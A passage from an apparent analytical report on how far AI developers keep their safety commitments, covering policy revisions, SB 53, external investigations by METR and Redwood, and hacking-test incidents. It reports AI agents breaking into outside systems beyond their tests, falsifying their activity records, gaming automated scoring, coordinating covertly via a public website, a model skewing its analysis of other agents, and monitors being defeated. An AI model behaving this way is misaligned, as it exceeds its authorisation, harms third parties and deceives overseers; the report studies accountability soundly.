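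This promise is coded as "narrowed". Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful companies went ahead, had not yet happened. It changed the promise openly and before any known event had triggered it, which is better conduct than releasing a model and then reinterpreting the rule. Still, anyone who had joined, funded or praised the company because of the old promise lost what they had relied on.

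A few promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
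| Strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race, Anthropic would seldom have the clear lead that the first promise requires, and the second promise would no longer apply if even one rival were careless. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

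In exchange, Anthropic made more promises that outsiders can check, though none of them obliges the company to stop. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, commission an outside review about once a year of whether it follows the policy's main procedures, and publicly grade its progress on a list of safety goals. By 2 April 2026 it had reported meeting two of the goals, by launching its planned security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Readers can verify the dates of the risk reports, but they have to take Anthropic's word on whether it met most of the goals.

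### Small amendments, and weaker pledges elsewhere

A company can also loosen a framework through small changes, which attract less attention than large rewrites. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its first policy in several cases. It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic then extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it also made the deadline much easier to meet.

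In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, including skilled employees acting alone. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It is another case of "narrowed", because it made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet.

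Not every amendment weakens a policy. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. According to its changelog, the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, its fourth amendment in less than five months, so anyone who quotes it needs to give the version.

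Other companies have also left themselves room to continue. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. xAI (2026) has an exception for certain types of release, and in its June 2026 framework it reserved the right to change its approach and said it expected significant changes as its models became more capable. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have not formally withdrawn from the Seoul promise to hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

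In a race between AI developers, whether a conditional safety promise holds depends on the least careful competitor as well as the company that made it. Suppose five companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases one without safeguards. If one of them breaks that promise, the other four can release theirs without breaking their word.

### Anthropic's second framework

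SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework legally binding, but the developer chooses which document to publish for this purpose. Anthropic supported the bill. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, according to Gallagher, and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and "thinner" is partly a judgement. Anthropic confirms the split in its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it wanted to keep that policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophic risk and would address legal requirements separately. The voluntary policy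 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while the compliance framework uses SB 53's much lower, numerical threshold.

The split plausibly has a practical reason. A company might want to update an experimental policy every few weeks without asking lawyers whether each change creates a violation. If its most ambitious document were legally binding, it might remove the ambitious parts. But the split also means that Anthropic could break its most detailed safety promises without violating the duty to follow its legal framework.

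The legal duty to publish a framework is coded as "kept". Anthropic never promised to make its voluntary policy binding, so it broke no promise by writing a second document. Whether it follows the second document is a separate question, and an auditor could easily find that it does without learning much. As Gallagher argues about proposals for outside audits, a company that writes an easy standard will probably pass.

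Anthropic's voluntary policy still carries some legal risk because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance framework. The company could face a penalty for lying in a voluntary risk report about a danger that meets the law's definition. The law therefore protects readers more against a false description of present risks in these reports than against a broken promise about future safeguards.

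### Does legal force produce honesty or caution?

Only one of the disputed promises was legally binding when events tested it.

| Promise | Legally binding at the time? | Code |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: deploy only below 50% on MASK | No, August 2025 was before SB 53 | Reinterpreted after the fact |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity | Yes | Reinterpreted after the fact |
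| Anthropic: pause if protections are inadequate | No, Anthropic had published a separate framework for the law | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: publish a framework under SB 53 | Yes | Kept |

An optimistic reading is that the law makes companies more honest. xAI, which faced no such law, released its coding model without mentioning the limit it had exceeded. OpenAI, with SB 53 in force, publicly explained its interpretation and acknowledged that its safeguards might appear to fall short. A company that may have to defend a decision to a prosecutor has a reason to record its grounds at the time. Every large developer must also now publish something that critics can compare with its conduct.

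The pessimistic reading is that companies promise less when their commitments become legally enforceable. Anthropic's separate framework is the best evidence for this. xAI also published a new framework at the last moment, on 31 December 2025, which copied part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk (xAI, 2025). Before 2026, a vague framework was mainly an embarrassment, but OpenAI's case shows that vagueness can now serve as a legal defence. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

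If the law is causing this caution, companies probably fear an official finding that they broke their own safety rules more than they fear the fine. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes.

SB 53 also does not seem to be why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. By February 2026 the company had already put its legal obligations into a separate document, so keeping the promise added little legal risk. Competition and the pressure on risk assessments, which Kaplan and Karnofsky gave as reasons, fit the timing better. Anthropic might have weakened the voluntary policy just as much without the law.

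Both readings can be right, because legal penalties affect promises and factual statements differently. A company can avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by making a weaker one, but it can avoid the penalty for a false statement about its tests only by telling the truth or saying less, and SB 53 limits how much it can leave out. Disclosures about present risks will therefore probably become somewhat more reliable, and promises about the future vaguer. Four cases are too few to confirm this, and three of them involve companies already under close scrutiny.

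Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, defends SB 53's lack of detailed requirements by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define good practice. If he is right, accepting weak promises may be worthwhile to get more truthful reports. Lawmakers could still strengthen the promises without writing technical standards. For example, SB 53 lets a developer announce a weakening of its framework up to 30 days after the change. Lawmakers could instead require the announcement several months before the developer releases a model that benefits from the change.

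Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its share prospectus can be compared with its other public statements. American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, so lawyers tend to describe its commitments there more cautiously than marketing staff would. If a prospectus says the company "may" take a safety measure and a blog post says it "will", the prospectus is the safer guide.

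### A pledge of computing power

Companies also make pledges outside their frameworks. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team would work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Citing several anonymous sources, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

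Although the pledge specified a number and a period, outsiders could not check it because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips between teams. Its code is "cannot be checked", although the available evidence points towards "broken". For any such pledge, a reader can ask what record would show that the company had kept it, and who outside the company would see that record.

### The training delay of November 2026

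A company can also take a safety measure before announcing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

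Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it also committed to wait 14 days after training any new leading model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

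Anthropic cannot recover the time and staff effort it has already used, but much of the delay was still a promise when Amodei announced it. Even if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, it had waited only about four weeks by the time of the announcement. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). Anthropic sets that standard and judges whether it has met it.

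The main doubt is whether a company that was not being cautious could have made the same announcement. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. If so, it could call a normal gap a pause and lose almost nothing. Another reader replied that a false pause would be so serious that someone inside the company would expose it. The transfer of more than 100 people strengthens this reply, because many employees would know whether it had happened.

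The announcement also benefited Anthropic. Amodei used the essay to propose five principles for AI legislation just before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company that wants to influence a law gains credibility by appearing to follow it first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

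Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

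The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research. The full automation of AI research would then come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their figure is not independent support. They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

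Critics have used such numbers to dismiss the whole announcement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei proposed a legal one of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

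But whether a delay is a good signal depends on its cost to the company, not its effect on the world. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic a lot in a close race and still postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, because other companies continue. Amodei argued that six weeks is very substantial when rivals are so close. The delay's stated purpose was also to make one model safer and harder to steal, which the AI Futures Project's estimate does not measure. Such a short postponement would be a good result only if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix serious weaknesses.

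The delay is some evidence about what Anthropic's leaders want. In June 2026 the company argued that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less than a coordinated one, according to a summary from Fudan University. That month the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the company's call for a slowdown was genuine. Five months later, Anthropic delayed a major training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A company that only wanted others to slow down would have been less likely to do this, though it might have accepted a short delay to make its appeal more convincing.

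The delay is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do next time. No rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy is known to have required the delay, and the delay doesn't oblige the company to do the same again. Steven Adler criticized earlier temporary slowdowns on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. That promise has no threshold, test or date, and it depends on the company's own belief.

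Outsiders will soon be able to check part of Anthropic's account of the delay. Anthropic can publish the date pretraining starts and, in its next risk report, say which security weaknesses it fixed during the delay. Amodei says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. They could confirm whether the training run had been ready to start in November, which determines how much Anthropic gave up by waiting.

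## External red-team and evaluation reports

The outside evaluators whom Amodei describes can check Anthropic's account of the delay only if their terms let them investigate it and publish their findings. A careless company can write a flattering system card by itself, but a flattering report from a respected outside group is harder to get, because the evaluators gain little by reassuring the public and lose much of their standing if they are wrong.

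An honest tester can publish a report that is accurate in every sentence but still misleading if the developer chose the questions and supplied the evidence, so the terms of the tester's work matter. Types of report also differ in how much they show about the developer's conduct. An evaluation tests a model and shows little about how the company behaves. A review assesses the developer's written argument that a model is safe, largely using the developer's evidence. An investigation reconstructs events, so it can come closest to showing what the developer did.

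### An independence checklist

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who chose the scope? Testers can find problems only where they may look.
2. What did the testers see, and for how long? If the developer selects the records, the testers need some way to check what is missing.
3. Who paid? Free computing counts as well as fees.
4. Who could redact the report or stop its publication? Developers have good reasons to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but testers should be free to say that something important is missing.
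5. Does the tester need the developer to invite it back? A group that depends on access has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money.

Who chooses what the testers examine usually matters most. Suppose a developer's safety work has ten parts, and a careless developer has serious problems in three of them. Testers who examine three parts at random, and recognise every problem they see, will miss all the problems about 29% of the time. If the developer picks the three parts, the testers can miss the problems every time. A clean report is therefore fairly good evidence when the parts are chosen at random and worthless when the developer chooses them, even if the testers work equally hard.

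### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how the agents behaved and the terms on which OpenAI let outsiders study them. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

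| Question | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Who chose the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. |
| What did the testers see, and for how long? | Six days on site over three visits. About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers. No use of the main model involved and no direct access to OpenAI's data systems. |
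| Who paid? | METR took no fee. It used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. |
| Who could redact or block the report? | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. METR could publish a statement on whether important information was missing. |
| Does the tester need to be invited back? | Yes. METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. |

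The investigators' access improved considerably during the work. OpenAI planned one two-day visit and started the team on about 80 selected transcripts. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because that was faster. Four days later, the team told OpenAI in a draft that the transcripts it had received, by then about 285, seemed to contain only a minority of the attack-related activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to study a much fuller set.

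The investigators checked that set by searching for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They traced 93 to an exact action and six more to a likely author. They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed this. The investigators' freedom to publish a limitation mattered a lot, because OpenAI supplied most of the missing records only after seeing the limitation in a draft.

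Money was probably a minor influence. METR is funded by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The free credits were worth about 0.6% of that. METR could have bought computing elsewhere, but it had no other way to get OpenAI's records.

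That dependence affected the report. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that the investigators were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That awareness influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but it changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. Readers can't compare the published text with the earlier drafts.

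According to the statement on redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. This is useful but narrow, because those conclusions concern the agents. OpenAI did remove some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. That context might matter more to a reader judging the company than it did to METR. OpenAI also limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts, down from more than 100 in METR's private report.

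Another weakness was that the transcripts were so long that the team had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. METR found that its analysis often favored the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. The investigators checked samples by hand, but were still less confident in their findings than they would have been about a simpler incident.

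### Did OpenAI control the terms?

The best-known criticism of the investigation appeared in The New York Times on 3 September 2026. The AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, posted an extract under a headline about watchdogs kept "on a short leash". Six days later Senator Richard Blumenthal cited the article in a letter to Sam Altman. Blumenthal (2026) said OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", allowing data on only one week and limiting other access.

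METR's account supports most of this. OpenAI set the dates, which span 18 days, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven days. "Dictated" is a less fair description of how the questions were chosen. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and six of the seven agreed questions closely match ones in it. But the agreed questions omit three topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

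The wider pattern soon became the most embarrassing omission. Researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The Next Web cautioned that account names and the use of Microsoft's cloud were only suggestive evidence of a link to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) then reported that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about the site from OpenAI, which made the link much firmer. According to Blumenthal, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the activity by June. If they are right, OpenAI already knew of a related episode when it agreed to terms that excluded any wider pattern.

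The dates have a reasonable explanation. OpenAI told METR that it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents that day, and the transcripts are consistent with that. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems that day. The investigators could not check this because it was outside their scope.

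The investigators have defended the arrangement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the exclusions, notes that METR took no payment, and calls the work "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. METR's report adds that OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming at an unusually busy time and that the company brought in outsiders before its own inquiry had finished. Most companies would find such early access uncomfortable, and it also gives them less time to polish their account of what happened.

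Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in The Guardian that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real*. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the one that investigates American air crashes, with legal protection for confidential information. They want it to work with groups like METR, so their complaint is about the investigators' legal position, not their competence.

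The two sides mostly agree about what the terms were but disagree about what to compare them with. OpenAI's investigation was much more open than a company's usual internal review and much less open than an air-crash inquiry. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but poor evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because none of the seven questions covers what the company's staff knew, when they noticed or how well they responded.

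### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far.

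METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

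The July incident fits that warning fairly well, though not exactly, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and only their activities were unauthorised. Still, METR published the warning before the public knew of the incident, and a developer writing its own report would have had less reason to include it.

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to METR's announcement as reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies reportedly had no other editorial control. A company could therefore keep a damaging non-public fact out of the public report, but could not rewrite the conclusion METR had drawn from it. The claim sometimes made that the companies had no right to approve the report is slightly too strong.

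On the checklist, METR's evaluation improves on the August OpenAI investigation mainly in scope. METR examined what agents could do, whether they might try to cause harm and whether safeguards would stop them, while the OpenAI investigation left safeguards out. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says this is less alarming than it sounds because the monitors had not covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had.

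Because METR covers four companies at once, no single company can stop the work by withdrawing, and a company that refuses to take part while its rivals agree will look bad. But the main conclusions apply to the group, so they don't show which company had the weakest monitoring. METR also had to accept some of the companies' claims, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. If one of those statements were false, METR's conclusion that monitoring the reasoning would probably work would be weaker.

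The report also assesses companies at a point in time instead of waiting for a model's release, an approach other testers could copy. METR thinks such assessments could happen periodically, which would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient moment or to leave out a risky internal model because it never goes on sale.

### Results printed in a developer's own card

The public often sees the results of external tests only as the developer's summary in a system card. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are a prominent example. The institute is a government body and doesn't need a developer's money, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

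That cooperation can come too late to inform the decision to release a model. The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google had released it.

Developers can also misreport outside testers' work by accident, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The error was corrected quickly, which shows that somebody was checking. Such checking is more likely when the testers are free to speak.

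A sentence in a card such as "the UK AI Security Institute tested our safeguards" therefore has little of the institute's authority. To answer the five questions, a reader needs to know what the institute chose to test, which version it had and for how long, and whether it could publish results the developer disliked. If the card omits this, the best next step is to look for the institute's own account, since it also publishes under its own name. METR, for instance, links to an incident report by the institute about agents that took unauthorised actions during the institute's hacking tests.

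Cards sometimes include outside findings that hurt the developer, such as the sevenfold rise in sabotage of safety research in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5. Such a finding is believable even in the developer's words, because the developer had an interest in leaving it out. A favourable finding in the same card deserves less weight unless the tester has published it too.

### Where outsiders changed the story

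Outside reports are most useful when they contradict what the developer has published or add something it left out. For example, METR's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks was more than twice the one Anthropic had reported.

The OpenAI investigation made a subtler change to the public account. Early coverage, including an article in The Decoder, said the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Among 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an AI classifier found interest in the scoring in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It classified the scoring as the main motive for about 60%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

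Other parts of the same report repeat what OpenAI told the investigators, which METR marks with phrases such as "OpenAI stated". OpenAI stated that the main model was a research model not meant for release, and that its own researchers could no longer use it either. It also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. These statements may all be true, but they are OpenAI's claims rather than METR's findings.

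OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, drawing partly on METR's work. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not try to confirm it. Where the two documents agree, they may not be independent sources.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are by design closer to repeating the developer's argument, because they start from it. For its first such review, METR (2025) had access to existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In 2026 it saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was "generally clearly represented" but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

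Anthropic revised that risk report while METR was working on it, so METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately. METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. Readers can see whether METR's opinion softened between the two, which they could not do with the OpenAI investigation.

News coverage can distort an outside report as easily as a developer can. Common Dreams made METR's findings sound more frightening than they were when it wrote that the agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated checks and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though it could not rule out a few worse cases.

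### Inviting testers can be cheap

A developer can gain a good deal from inviting outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI also benefited during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because it could point to independent researchers when few people would have trusted its own account.

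An external evaluation can be inexpensive if the developer keeps the most sensitive subjects out of scope. Six days of access, some staff time and computing credits are a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. A careless developer could afford them as easily as a careful one, so by Spence's condition, inviting evaluators doesn't by itself distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

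The risk of what the testers will find can separate them. In early August, OpenAI could not know everything that three experienced researchers would notice in the transcripts, and it let them keep looking after their drafts had become less comfortable for the company. The published report describes roughly 1,200 agents cooperating without permission, a finding no company would choose to publicize. But OpenAI had already disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack, so much of the damage was done before the team arrived, and refusing an investigation might have hurt it more than allowing a limited one.

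OpenAI later allowed outside testing of one of the subjects that the August terms had excluded. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of openness than the first invitation was, because safeguards are the developer's own work. The August report did not end the relationship, which could mean that OpenAI tolerates criticism or that METR had been tactful enough to be invited back.

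### Anthropic's incidents and the meaning of a refusal

METR was also due to review several incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have gone beyond its test environment. The company reports that the incidents involved three models and dated back to April.

No such review had appeared on METR's site by 5 December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, and also lists an assessment of how far AI has sped up research at the company. It presents none of these as an investigation of the incidents. METR's work at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication, so more than four months is a long time. The review could be unfinished, or the two sides might not have agreed on terms. The delay is reason to keep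 asking about the review, but Anthropic has not yet broken a promise, since there is no known deadline.

Anthropic has also declined to give Congress some information. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs and for answers to questions about the incidents. On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. One question was how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

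Anthropic could reasonably withhold the logs, because they can contain details that would help attackers. A count is much harder to exploit. Anthropic may have left it out because it was embarrassing, or because the company had no reliable figure, which would itself be informative.

According to Fortune, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of other cases, and that the company refused to answer. The German website came to light afterwards. Readers who had treated the refusal as bad news would have been right, but one example doesn't establish a rule.

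A refusal is most informative when the developer could have agreed at little risk. Confidential access removes much of the usual excuse of protecting trade secrets, because testers can see them without publishing them. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. If three rivals have opened similar records to the same tester on similar terms, a fourth company's refusal is even more suspicious.

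A company may be missing from an outside report because it declined to take part or because the tester never asked. METR's report in May, for example, covered four developers but not xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. Readers can tell which happened only if the tester publishes its unsuccessful requests, with the date and the reason the company gave.

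## Incident reports

A developer usually loses something by publishing an incident report, so its admissions deserve more trust than the reassurances in a system card. But a developer can wait to publish until someone else is about to reveal the failure, or admit only what outsiders already know. A report's value as evidence of the developer's conduct therefore depends on who found the problem, how long the developer knew about it before publishing, and what the developer left out.

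By the summer of 2026, models from several developers had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The incidents were similar, so the developers' responses can be compared unusually directly, and they were very different.

### Who disclosed what, and when

In the table, "forced" means that a journalist or outside researcher already had the story. No court or regulator is known to have compelled any of these disclosures.

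| Date | Disclosure | Who found the event | How long the discloser had known | Volunteered or forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | Hugging Face | About three days | Volunteered |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and the two companies traced it to OpenAI | One day, though some staff had seen warning signs since late May | Volunteered, under pressure |
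| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins | Anthropic | Six days | Volunteered |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports more incidents | The institute | Unclear | Volunteered |
| 6 August | Meta confirms one incident | Unclear | Unclear | Forced |
| Early September | OpenAI confirms that its agents used a German wiki as a message board | Outside researchers, though OpenAI staff reportedly knew already | Reportedly weeks | Forced |
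| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini got into three companies' websites | Unclear | About two months | Forced |

OpenAI came forward quickly, but it had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face was still investigating, and OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that the address of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's evidence. Hugging Face could probably have traced the intrusion to OpenAI by itself. OpenAI deserves credit for delaying only one day, but that is little evidence of what it does when nobody else is close to finding out.

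OpenAI also gave a flattering impression of how it had learned of the attack when it wrote in its first post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). An alert on 19 July did lead OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems six days earlier. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out about its own connection to the attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

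Anthropic could have kept quiet much more easily than OpenAI. It began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, found all three incidents by 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) three days later. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, the incidents might never have become known, so its report is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's.

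The timing did make the report less damaging to Anthropic, because OpenAI had just admitted to something worse. Anthropic ended its post by listing ways its incidents were milder. It also had to explain why nobody at the company or its testing partner had noticed the earliest incidents, which dated from April, for about three months.

Anthropic's summary is milder than the details that follow it. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that its older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued its attack "in some cases" after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet. In the details, it reported that the model had eventually recognised the target as real in all four relevant runs, but had never stopped for that reason. Those runs caused the most serious harm, including access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic also reported that its newest model had stopped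 when it realised its target was real. It warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but still counted the newest model's behaviour among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so it had less to lose than a company by reporting incidents in its own tests. Its report is useful evidence that such failures also happened outside AI developers, but readers can infer little from it about how a developer under commercial pressure would behave.

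### Google's reason for keeping quiet

Google's incidents happened in May, in a test run by Irregular, a security firm that several AI developers use. Google knew about them in July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report. The news was public by the evening of 18 September, US time, when *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

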